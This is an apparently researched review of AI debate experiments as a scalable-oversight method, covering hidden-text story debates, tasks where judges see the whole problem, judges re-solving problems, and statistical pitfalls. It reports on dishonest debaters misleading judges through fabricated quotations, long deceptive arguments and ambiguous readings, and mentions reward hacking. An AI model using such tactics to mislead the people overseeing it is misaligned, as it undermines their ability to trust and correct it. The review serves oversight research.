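In the tournament, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters made up more quotations. GPT-4's debates in the study by Michael and colleagues fit the same pattern, since its main fault was failing to introduce new text. Some of the persuasiveness that the ratings measure may be skill at finding the right line.

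### Where the improvement comes from

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations contribute by having GPT-4-Turbo debaters only quote, only argue, or do both, as in the main experiment. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it gave the debater with the wrong answer more opportunity to persuade the judge. They kept the combined format anyway, reasoning that people find it more natural to read.

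The one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues had no condition with arguments alone, but it also found that quotations helped people who could search the story and that adding arguments to the quotations did not help further. In the later study, 81% of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

Khan and colleagues let debates run for up to six rounds and found that model judges were most accurate after one or two. After the second round, GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became markedly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. The experimenters suspect that the debater with the wrong answer grows more persuasive as the debate continues, and that accuracy would decline less if the honest debater (the one with the correct answer) found better quotations. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question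 the debaters, and model judges were less accurate when a model asked questions during the debate. This surprised the experimenters, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever it is unsure about.

Rebuttal may matter less than expected. Arnesen and colleagues tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side but neither speaker has seen the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate, so most of debate's advantage came from letting the judge compare both cases rather than from the debaters attacking each other's claims.

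The judges' errors support a similar conclusion. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both read the debates in which the judge chose wrongly and recorded one or more causes for each.

| Cause of a wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | Khan and colleagues (model debaters) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked something in the debate | 38% | 25% |
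| False intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Correct answer is only implicit in the story | 4% | 14% |

In the typical error with model debaters, the story contained a line that settled the question or refuted a false claim, but the honest debater quoted something else or repeated an earlier quotation. Khan and colleagues attributed only 2% of errors to faulty logic by the judge. In another 26%, quotations could not easily establish the correct answer.

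In the human debates, the judges themselves were more often at fault, and in a quarter of the wrong verdicts they had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait at least one more round. This could still help even though extra rounds didn't in the later study, because the judge there always read three rounds and couldn't stop early. These percentages rest on few cases, since 16% of 154 debates is about 25.

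### Finding evidence or judging arguments

These results support a five-premise argument that hidden-text debates mostly test how well the debaters retrieve evidence, and only secondarily how well the judge assesses reasoning.

1. The judge can answer the questions once it has the right passages. The model judge scored 92.5% with the full text.
2. A few short passages are usually enough. The human debates got judges to 84% by revealing 3.5% of the story.
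3. The judge doesn't have to decide whether a passage is genuine, because a program does that.
4. The debaters' own arguments add little or nothing to the quotations.
5. When the judge goes wrong, the usual reason is that the honest debater failed to show it the right passage.

If all five are true, the judge's accuracy depends mainly on whether someone finds the decisive lines. A high score would then mostly reflect successful search, and we would learn little about whether a judge can follow an argument that is too hard for it.

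The first and third premises hold by design. The second has good support, though 3.5% is an average, and the answers to some questions are spread across the whole story. The fourth has weaker support than it seems to, because the comparison used only one model as the judge and may not have kept the quotations the same across conditions. A debater who writes only quotations has room for more of them, so the judge may have seen more of the story. A cleaner test would fix the set of quotations and vary only the arguments around them. Parrish and colleagues came close to this by showing the same quotations with and without arguments, but their judges also had the story.

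The fifth premise relies on hindsight. A researcher who knows the right answer and has the story open can nearly always think of a better quotation, so "poor use of evidence" is an easy verdict to reach. Michael and colleagues had debaters with practice in arguing and still gave that label to almost half the errors, but they also found plenty of fault with the judges.

Judging also appears to take some skill even when the debaters have done the searching. On identical transcripts from the 400 questions, stronger judge models were more accurate than weaker ones. In a transcript published by Arnesen and colleagues, the debaters disagree about why a family is travelling together. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a woman who looks forward to a "good-sized community" and plenty of babies. The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes the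 grandfather's boast about his hundred million dollars. Each then claims that its opponent has misread the quotation. No program can settle that dispute, so the judge has to decide which line bears on the family's motives.

That is reasoning, but of a kind the judge could already do. Anyone who could answer the question after reading the story can tell a remark about inheritance from a reason for a journey. The argument therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that hidden-text debates test judgment on material the judge can already understand, and the debaters mainly contribute by choosing which small part of a long text the judge will see. The 60% of the gap that debate recovered is good evidence about supervisors who could understand the decisive facts if somebody found them, but much weaker evidence about supervisors who couldn't.

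Khan and colleagues accept part of this, acknowledging that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information and that future systems may be stronger in reasoning or some other skill. They also admit that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up another story in which that answer is true, and a judge who has never seen the original could not find out. Their own comparison supports this, since the judge did worst when debaters could argue but not quote. They attribute that result to how easily the dishonest debater could then lie.

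They reply that any useful debate will also have this dependence. They expect debates to rest on evidence that the judge can trust, such as established sources, data or, in physics, experimental results. On that view, a debater's skill at finding evidence is part of what makes debate useful, and experiments should include it. This seems right for many questions. If someone can vouch for the report of a drug trial, a supervisor who wants to know whether the trial reported a side effect is in much the same position as a judge who wants to know why a pilot left a space station.

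It is unclear how far the reply extends. The stories run to about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work if debaters had to draw on a whole scientific literature. Evidence may also conflict, in which case a genuine quotation from one study settles less than a quotation from a single story that is the only source. And some knowledge isn't written down in any passage that a debater could quote. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition and patterns absorbed from many examples. A radiologist who has seen thousands of scans may know that one looks wrong without being able to say why.

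Verified quotations may also have prevented a known problem in these experiments. In earlier debates at OpenAI about counterintuitive physics problems, which had no system of verified evidence, dishonest debaters could make long, multi-step arguments. Both sides knew the conclusion was false, but neither could confidently identify the wrong step. Michael and colleagues report that such arguments caused no significant problem in their own debates, and they list quoted evidence among several differences between the two settings. An opponent can usually quote a line that conflicts with a false claim about a story, but may have nothing similar to quote against a false step in a long derivation, even if the judge can see the entire problem.

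## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

A judge that has the whole problem could in principle find the answer without help, so debate is useful here only if it makes the judge more accurate than it is alone. Kenton and colleagues ran a large early test of this, using the same debaters and judges on tasks with and without a text hidden from the judge. Their models date from 2023 and 2024 and have long since been replaced by better ones, so the scores of particular models are now mainly of historical interest. The contrast between the two kinds of task still matters, and later experiments have reproduced parts of it.

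### Nine tasks and four judges

Three of the nine tasks hid a text from the judge: BoolQ, QuALITY and GPQA-extractive. The QuALITY task used the questions that Khan and colleagues had selected. GPQA-extractive was the version of GPQA in which only the debaters could read an expert's explanation.

In five tasks the judge saw everything the debaters saw: MMLU (exam questions), GPQA (science questions, without the explanation), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). The ninth task, MMMU, had college-level questions with images that both the judge and the debaters could see.

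The experimenters drew 128 questions from each task. For most multiple-choice tests, they kept the correct answer and one random wrong answer, whereas Khan and colleagues had picked the most tempting wrong answer. A random wrong answer is often easier to rule out, which probably raised the scores for direct answering and left less room for debate to improve on them.

Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, writing at most 150 words per turn. They wrote four drafts of each argument, and Pro 1.5 chose the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Pro 1.5 itself, and they gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. Of these judges, only Pro 1.5 could read images, so the image task had no judge weaker than the debaters.

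GSM8K needed more preparation because its 8,500 math word problems have numerical answers and come with no wrong answers to choose from. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem. One that produced the right number when run was used as the correct answer, and one that produced a different number was used as the wrong answer.

In a sample problem from Kenton and colleagues' paper, Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. She needs 15 stretches of 20 minutes, which makes 300 minutes, or 5 hours. A wrong program might leave out the conversion to hours and return 300. The judge can look for a faulty line in the code, or it can solve the problem itself and pick the program that returns 5.

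This method produces wrong answers containing mistakes that a model made. It also excludes any problem that the model solved on all 32 attempts or on none, since the debate needs one correct program and one incorrect program. The wrong answers in PrOntoQA are more artificial, because the experimenters took a correct chain of reasoning and reversed its statements, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa.

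### What debate added for each judge

The table shows how each judge did after a debate, compared with answering directly.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Judge sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

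The second column pools the three hidden-text tasks, and the third pools the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden. On the image task, Pro 1.5 did about equally well with and without a debate (*p* = 0.11).

The *p*-values come from a permutation test. For each question, a program randomly either swaps the verdict after a debate with the verdict from direct answering or leaves them in place. It then recalculates the difference in accuracy, and repeats the whole process 10,000 times. If debate had no effect, the real difference would look like a typical shuffled one. For GPT-3.5, about 3.7% of shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

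That is weak evidence for a benefit, because the experimenters made the same comparison for four judges. The simplest correction, multiplying the *p*-value by four, gives about 0.15. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate had little or no benefit when the judge saw everything.

They set aside the results for Pro 1.5, which had no gap to close, and for Gemma 7B, which they think was too weak to learn much from a debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. It also warns that a weak model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts become very noisy, making it a bad stand-in for a human supervisor. Without Pro 1.5 and Gemma 7B, the only informative judges for the capability gap are GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0. Their results were similar enough that we shouldn't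 read much into one passing the 5% threshold and the other missing it.

Debate beat consultancy on the tasks where the judge sees the whole problem, a result that earlier experiments had shown only on QuALITY. But Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat, and a supervisor who can answer directly has no reason to use debate just because it beats consultancy.

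The experimenters then varied the procedure to see whether some detail was holding debate back. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Nor did letting one debater reply to the other within a round, or showing the judge six worked examples first. Choosing the best of four drafts made the debaters more persuasive but didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. (Asking the judge to reason step by step either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.)

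Kenton and colleagues call the results for extra rounds and extra drafts mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Selecting the most persuasive draft is a simple way to approximate training a debater to win, and extra rounds allow more rebuttal, which is supposed to expose false arguments. They add that trained debaters might make better use of later rounds, a possibility that an experiment with untrained debaters can't rule out.

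### Which gap limited accuracy

On the hidden-text tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text, even Gemma 7B, which got no benefit from the debates. So the judges had enough skill to use the text, and reading it helped them more than hearing two strong advocates quote from it. Stronger judges were usually more accurate under every procedure, so skill mattered too, but the main limit on each judge's accuracy was the missing text.

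Pro 1.5 gives the clearest comparison because the judge and debaters were the same model in both kinds of task, so there was never a capability gap. Debate improved the judge's accuracy when the text was hidden and reduced it when nothing was hidden, so the improvement must have come from the debaters' access to the text. This result doesn't show whether debate closes a capability gap, so the evidence on that question has to come largely from the two middle judges.

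Debate helped those two judges when the text was hidden from them, but helped little or not at all when it wasn't. This suggests that debate is much better at giving the judge facts than at making up for a lack of skill, though other differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern.

One difference is how much room the judge has to improve. The debater, Pro 1.5, answering alone, got 88% of the hidden-text questions right with the text in view, and 84% of the text-only questions, where nothing is hidden. Suppose a judge answering directly scores 50% on the first kind and 70% on the second. If debate closed 60% of the gap between the judge's score and the debater's, the judge would gain 23 points on the hidden-text questions but only 8 on the text-only ones. So we should expect a smaller gain on text-only questions even if debate worked equally well on both.

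I don't think this explains the whole difference, though the point depends on the invented 70%.

The pooled tasks contain 640 questions, so a single score near 70% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. An 8-point gain would probably have shown up clearly for both judges.

The hidden-text tasks also differ from the others in that a program verified the debaters' quotations, while on the other tasks the debaters could offer only their own words. Comparing the two kinds of task therefore can't separate the effect of giving the judge a missing text from the effect of giving it evidence it can trust.

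Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the judges lacked practice. Developers fine-tune language models (train them further on chosen examples) largely to answer questions, and rarely to weigh two opposing cases. This would lower accuracy after any debate, but when the judge can't see the text, the new facts it learns from the debate could easily make up for it. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, a follow-up project, supports the suspicion. Before its GPT-3.5 judge was fine-tuned on debates, no debater made the judge more accurate than it was with no debate. Training didn't always work, however, and the results were again negative when the experimenters trained judges on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

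How much a better debater helped also depended on the kind of task. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 with four drafts, by how often they won one-round debates before a Pro 1.5 judge. When a text was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters made it more accurate. When nothing was hidden, the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less between debaters. The experimenters suggest that a judge without the text depends more on what the debaters say. A judge that sees the whole problem can ignore a poor debater's arguments, but may also ignore a good debater's.

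### The same science questions with and without an explanation

The nine tasks differ in subject and difficulty as well as in what the judge can see. GPQA offers a closer comparison because it appears in both groups. In both versions the judge sees a question in biology, chemistry or physics and two possible answers, so direct answering is the same task. Only the debaters' material differs. If debate helped much more when the debaters had the explanation, that would seem to isolate the effect of an information gap.

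But the explanation also widens the gap in knowledge between debaters and judge, in addition to creating a gap in access. An expert wrote it to show why the correct answer is correct, so a debater who reads it learns which answer is right. GPQA is hard enough that the debater may not have known. Without the explanation, both debaters may be guessing, and the honest one may defend the right answer with a wrong argument.

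The GPQA explanation also favours the debater with the right answer. A debater with the wrong answer can usually find a few lines in a QuALITY story that seem to support it, but nearly every useful line in a GPQA explanation supports the other debater. Once a program has verified a quotation from the explanation, the judge is in effect reading part of the answer key. A judge could pick the right answer by noticing which debater had the better quotations, without understanding the chemistry.

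A fairer pair of conditions would give the debaters a textbook chapter that contains the relevant principles but doesn't mention the question. The debaters would have to apply the principles themselves, and the one with the wrong answer could also quote from the chapter. A third condition could show the explanation to the judge as well, to test whether the judge can use it. Kenton and colleagues include that full-text baseline for GPQA-extractive.

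The GPQA pair is also small, with 128 questions. At that size, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. The experimenters tested for significance only after pooling tasks of the same type, so their result for hidden-text tasks doesn't show how much of the benefit came from GPQA. In the GPT-3.5 project, debate with untrained models also didn't work on the version without the explanation, and GPQA had too few questions to fine-tune a judge.

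### Repeating the mathematics experiment

Another team repeated the GSM8K experiment in 2024 with a wider range of models. They generated a wrong answer, with a supporting solution, for each of 100 problems. The judges were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Seven models debated, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each debate lasted one round.

The results were similar, with debate doing only slightly better than consultancy and not consistently beating direct answering. The team also rated the seven debaters by having each debate all the others. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate, unlike in the experiments with hidden stories.

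The ratings may partly measure how much a debater resembles its judge. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge most often favored the larger Llama 2 model. Both GPT judges ranked the Llama 2 7B debater last, while neither Llama judge did. If judges prefer writing like their own, a high rating is weaker evidence that a debater can explain a calculation, which would weaken any link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

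The design has other weaknesses. When GPT-4o judges a debate between small Llama models, the judge is stronger than the debaters, so only some of the pairings resemble oversight. The debates have a single round, so the debaters cannot rebut each other. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The replication makes it less likely that the first mathematics result was specific to Gemini models, but both experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

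*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) kept the mathematics problems and the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, but gave some of the debaters a calculator. It also changed the measure to how much an AI system gains by arguing for the truth. To find this, the experimenters ran the procedure once with the system arguing for each side and compared its scores. For training, this gain matters as much as the judge's accuracy, because a system that scores equally well with either answer has no incentive to be honest.

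### Newer models and human judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds for recent models and for people. Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten pairs of statements on each of ten topics, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One topic was mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, with no hidden text and no program to verify quotations.

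Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, instead of a separate group answering directly. The table gives the accuracy of model judges that were not told to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
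| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate significantly helped one of the five large models. The small Gemma model's accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, and the other two small models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

This confirms two of the findings from 2024 with much stronger models. Debate still gives no consistent benefit over direct answering when the judge has the whole question, and it can make a very weak judge less accurate. The evidence that debate harms a judge close to the debaters in ability is weaker, since the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy wasn't significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy didn't reappear with that judge, whose accuracy fell by similar amounts after both. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that for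 debate to succeed, the debaters must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experimenters also weakened some model judges by instructing them to hold a false belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 4% to 20%. Neither an information gap nor a capability gap describes this weakness well, because the judge probably has the relevant fact and could use it. The experimenters told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how a model reconciles those two instructions.

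The experimenters recruited non-experts online and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief. After the debates, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028), consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 people answering correctly. In a separate group that questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This comparison is hard to interpret because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group. Someone who guesses has an even chance of being right each time, so a group that starts at 41% could drift back towards 50% without learning anything. Some participants held false beliefs and weren't guessing, but we can't tell how many. The final 57.6% also has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true figure could be 50%.

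Results from other groups in the study make it more likely that debate really helped. One group read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading, and drift cannot explain a rise from that starting point, but the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.118). The discussion added nothing. Participants who answered a question about a different claim within the same topic reached 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. Debate probably helped these people, but about two in five of their answers were still wrong.

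### Whether lay people lack facts or skill

Carro and colleagues treat their human judges as having a capability gap, although reading a reliable article might have corrected many of them, as in the supersonic aviation example. They note that the statements are hard because their content is specialized, and that they don't require long chains of reasoning. If so, these judges mostly had an information gap, and debate helped by giving them information they could have found in the article.

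Their explanation of the results supports the same conclusion. They suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. The large models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so the debates contained little that was new to them and more that was new to the human judges.

There is a good argument that choosing well in this experiment also took skill, because nobody verified what the debaters said. A participant who read one argument that airlines had once flown passengers at supersonic speed, and another that they hadn't, could not look up either claim. The participant had to judge which account was more plausible, notice when a debater avoided a point, or connect a claim to something already known. An expert would be better at these skills, partly from knowing more. Without verified evidence,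 a debater's claims are useful information only if the judge can tell which to believe.

Human judges did much better in the experiments with hidden stories, where they were right 84% to 88% of the time. The questions and participants were very different, so we can't attribute the whole difference to verification. But we would expect this result if people can easily use a missing fact once someone vouches for it, and struggle when they must also decide whether it is true.

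The kind of weakness a judge has must matter as well as its size, because the results don't fit a single scale from small gaps to large ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, but they also report that the gap was largest for people and for the small models. Debate helped the people and made the small models judge worse. People who don't know about supersonic aircraft can still follow an argument about them, whereas a small model may be unable to follow the argument even if it knows the facts.

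A full-text baseline would help separate these explanations. One group of participants could read a reliable article on the topic, with no debate, and answer the same questions. If they scored close to 100%, the original judges mainly lacked facts. Another group could read the debate with its true factual claims marked as verified. If their accuracy rose well above 57.6%, much of the difficulty was in deciding whom to believe.

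## When the judge solves the problem itself

A judge who sees the whole problem can ignore the debaters, work out the answer and vote for whichever side agrees with it. This is sensible for the judge, but it spoils the experiment, because a correct verdict then shows that the judge could solve the problem and doesn't show how well it would judge one it couldn't solve. The judges in the hidden-story experiments couldn't do this, because they were asked questions, such as why a pilot left a space station, that nobody can answer without reading the story.

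Re-solving the problem is more tempting in mathematics than in most subjects, because the problem statement usually contains everything needed to solve it. The answer is often a single number, so a judge can compare its own result with the debaters' without reading their reasoning. The scoring rule can also encourage re-solving. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge must decide only whether a solution's final answer is correct. A judge that finds a mistake in the working still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and can no longer trust the rest of the solution, so it may have to derive the answer itself. The paper lists this as a limitation, because finding one error should be much easier than solving the problem.

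One problem from that paper shows the difference between following an argument and solving the problem again. During the day, a boss puts nine letters, numbered in order of arrival, one at a time on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters? A trained model answered 128. Its argument was that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gives 2⁷ possibilities, and that letter 9 always comes first. The judge, working without a critic, went through these steps and accepted them.

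But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive late in the afternoon, after some of the older letters have been typed. If *k* older letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of *k* + 1 places in the order or be absent, and adding up the cases gives 704. A judge who worked this out would have rejected 128 without finding the faulty assumption.

### How re-solving changes the average

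The following model is invented for illustration. Each question has two possible answers. Working alone, the judge solves a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest, getting half of those right. After a debate, it correctly answers a share *a* of the questions it couldn't solve alone, but the debaters talk it out of the correct answer on a share *r* of those it had solved.

direct accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2

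debate accuracy = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Let *a* be 0.76, about the accuracy that Khan and colleagues' model judge reached with hidden stories.

| Solved alone (*s*) | Talked out of (*r*) | Direct answering | After a debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 50% | 76% | 26 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 80% | 90.4% | 10.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 80% | 84.4% | 4.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 80% | 78.4% | −1.6 |

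The debates are equally helpful on the unsolved questions in every row, but the gain from debate ranges from 26 points to slightly below zero. If the judge solves 60% of the questions alone, the gain disappears once the debaters persuade it to abandon about 17% of its correct answers. If it solves 80% alone, the gain disappears at 6.5%. The better a judge is at the task, the smaller the share of correct answers it can lose before debate looks useless.

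Debate can therefore help on the questions that matter most for oversight, the ones a supervisor can't answer, even when the average gain is zero. Small gains are also easy to miss. The five text-only tasks where Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge had 640 questions in total. With the values in the third row, an experiment of that size would find a statistically significant gain only about 60% of the time. The results for their two informative judges, one just inside the 5% threshold and one outside it, are roughly what we might see if debate helped as much as it does in that row.

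We can't tell from the average alone whether this happened. When Carro and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge debates, its accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. If the fall was real, very different explanations fit the model. The debates may have been no help on the questions the judge couldn't solve (*a* = 0.5) and made it get about 9% of the others wrong. Or they may have helped as much as in the table and made it get about 20% of the others wrong.

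The model makes some strong assumptions. It assumes that the judge either solves a question or guesses at random, but real judges also have hunches and confident wrong beliefs, so they can do worse than chance on misleading questions. It also assumes that reading a debate never helps the judge solve a problem on its own. The least safe assumption is that *a* stays the same as *s* rises, because a judge who solves 80% of the questions has only the hardest 20% left, and the debaters may struggle with those too.

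### When the debaters can't solve it either

Khan and colleagues ran into this difficulty before they settled on hidden stories. Valentine, a member of the team, described the early trials in an online comment. The team gave the judge and the debaters the same material and hoped that debate would make the judge more accurate than it was alone. With GPT-4 in both roles, this mostly failed. On questions the judge already answered well, the transcript seemed to add noise and lower its accuracy. On questions it answered badly, the debaters couldn't make valid arguments either, because they were the same model.

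In the illustration's terms, *r* was above zero and *a* was close to one half. The gain is then −*sr*, so debate can only do harm. Choosing easier or harder questions doesn't help, because it only changes which of the two problems dominates.

Valentine doesn't consider these failures strong evidence against debate. The team spent only a few weeks on the attempts and did no training, and better prompts or choosing among several drafts might have worked. Valentine also argues that debate could be useful for oversight even if a model can't improve its own answers by debating itself.

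A debater much stronger than the judge avoids the dilemma, because a question can be too hard for the judge but easy for the debater. Suppose the judge can solve 60 questions out of 100, and the debater can solve those 60 and some others. If the debater solves 65, it has a sound argument for only 5 of the 40 questions the judge can't solve. Even a judge who recognized every sound argument would be right on only about 56% of those 40, counting lucky guesses. If the debater solves 95, the same judge could reach about 94%.

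These are upper limits, and the debater with the wrong answer is as strong as its opponent. Stronger debaters could raise *r* as well as *a*.

Valentine proposed that GPT-5, once it came out, debate before a GPT-4 judge on tasks where GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4. If the judge did no better with the debates than alone, Valentine would count that against debate. This test needs a task that the judge does badly alone. Carro and colleagues' debates before GPT-4o came close, but that judge was already right 86% of the time without them, which left little room for improvement.

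In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer debater-judge pairs on code, logic and mathematics, including one where Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. They found that debate improved on consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This fits the view that a strong debater is necessary but not sufficient, since the judge must also be able to follow an argument for an answer it couldn't find itself. But beating consultancy doesn't show that the judges did better than they would have alone.

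### When the judge reasons for itself

Kenton and colleagues found, to their surprise, that asking judges to explain their reasoning before answering tended to lower accuracy or make no significant difference. They normally told judges to state only an answer. In this variation, they asked for an explanation that included the strengths and weaknesses of each debater's arguments. If a judge's own working is valuable, writing it down should help the judge do better.

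They suspect that a weak judge who reasons for itself relies on its own solution and disregards the stronger debaters' reasoning, which may be better. This is plausible, but it is only a hypothesis. Researchers could check it by counting how often a judge solves the problem from scratch in its written reasoning, and testing whether those verdicts are worse than the rest.

The normal setting, in which the judge must answer at once, also made it harder for the judge to solve the problem itself, at least on longer calculations. The judge couldn't write down intermediate results, but the debaters' arguments may have included them. Some of the benefit of debate in these experiments might therefore come from steps that the judge could have worked out itself if it had been allowed to write before answering.

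*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests the opposite. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, became much less reliable when the experimenters removed its private reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words. This judge was a newer model and faced debaters who were training to win its vote, so it may have benefited more from careful checking.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, the set of logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion about Fae is true. In 11 of these 12, the judge made a logical error of its own, and in the other the honest debater argued badly. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this.

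When the judge could not see the story, Khan and colleagues mostly blamed the honest debater's poor use of evidence, which a better debater could have avoided. But on the logic puzzles, the right objection was often already in the transcript, so a better debater might have changed little.

Twelve debates is a small sample, and the judge was the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap. Reading only the failures also can't show how often a debater's objection saved the judge from a mistake. A logical error doesn't prove that the judge was solving the problem itself, because a judge can also make one while trying to follow a debater's argument.

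The other 12 failures came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, and had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater read it in a way that supported its own answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in two more, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, nobody could have settled the question without outside information.

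### Ways to detect or limit re-solving

An experimenter could score only the questions that the judge gets wrong alone, but luck then distorts the result. A judge with *s* = 0.6 solves 60 questions out of 100, guesses 20 correctly and guesses 20 wrongly. If it answers those last 20 again, it will get about ten right by guessing, so a worthless debate would seem to raise its accuracy on them from 0% to about 50%. This effect, called regression to the mean, also distorts scores on the 80 questions that the judge first got right. The judge would get only about 70 of them right a second time, so the same debate would seem to lower its accuracy on them from 100% to about 88%.

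The remedy is to use one set of the judge's attempts to choose the questions and another to measure its accuracy. For example, an experimenter could ask the judge each question eight times and set aside those it gets right every time. A judge guessing between two answers would get all eight right on about one question in 256. On the remaining questions, the experimenter compares fresh direct answers with verdicts after a debate. This is easy with a language model but doesn't work with people, who remember their earlier answers. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem with people by choosing questions that other readers had got wrong when hurried.

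Removing the questions the judge solves also shrinks the dataset. If the judge solves 60% of 640 questions, 256 remain, and an accuracy of 76% on those has a margin of error of about five points. The remaining questions will include a disproportionate share of bad ones, as the six ambiguous failures on TruthfulQA suggest.

Carro and colleagues recorded the judge's answer before and after a debate. This method lets experimenters keep all the questions and separate the answers that debate corrected from those it changed from right to wrong. If the judges also state their confidence, experimenters can see who benefits. In Carro and colleagues' debates, people who were less confident at the start gained more, as we would expect if they were mostly guessing.

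Judges' early answers or beliefs can also show whether opposite effects are cancelling out in an average. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) grouped people by their beliefs about COVID-19 before they judged factual claims about it. After debates, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% among those with mainstream beliefs and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. The overall gain of about seven points therefore didn't hide a loss in either group.

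Asking a person for an answer before the debate can change how they judge it. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and someone who might have relied on the debate has now tried the problem first. People may also change their answers on a second look without any debate, so the experiment needs a control group that answers twice with nothing in between. A model judge can give its two answers in separate sessions, with no memory of the first.

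Training the judge on practice questions may also teach it the subject or what wrong answers usually look like. The follow-up project that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to judge debates therefore also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and correct answers, but without the debates. The judge with debates was about six percentage points more accurate than the blind one, and GPT-4o mini gained about as much. These gains are better evidence that debate can help across a capability gap than a comparison with an untrained judge would be. But training a blind judge only shows how accurate a judge can become without debates, and doesn't prevent the judge with debates from solving the problem itself. The method also requires two rounds of training and enough questions with known answers, which a supervisor of superhuman systems wouldn't have for the hardest questions.

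Harder problems make the judge less able to find the answer itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, but the judge model still solved about 66% of them alone. Few of these could be lucky guesses, because the problems aren't multiple choice. The model it supervised reached about 75% at its peak. Even if the two models failed on entirely different problems, the judge could solve more than half of those that the stronger model got right.

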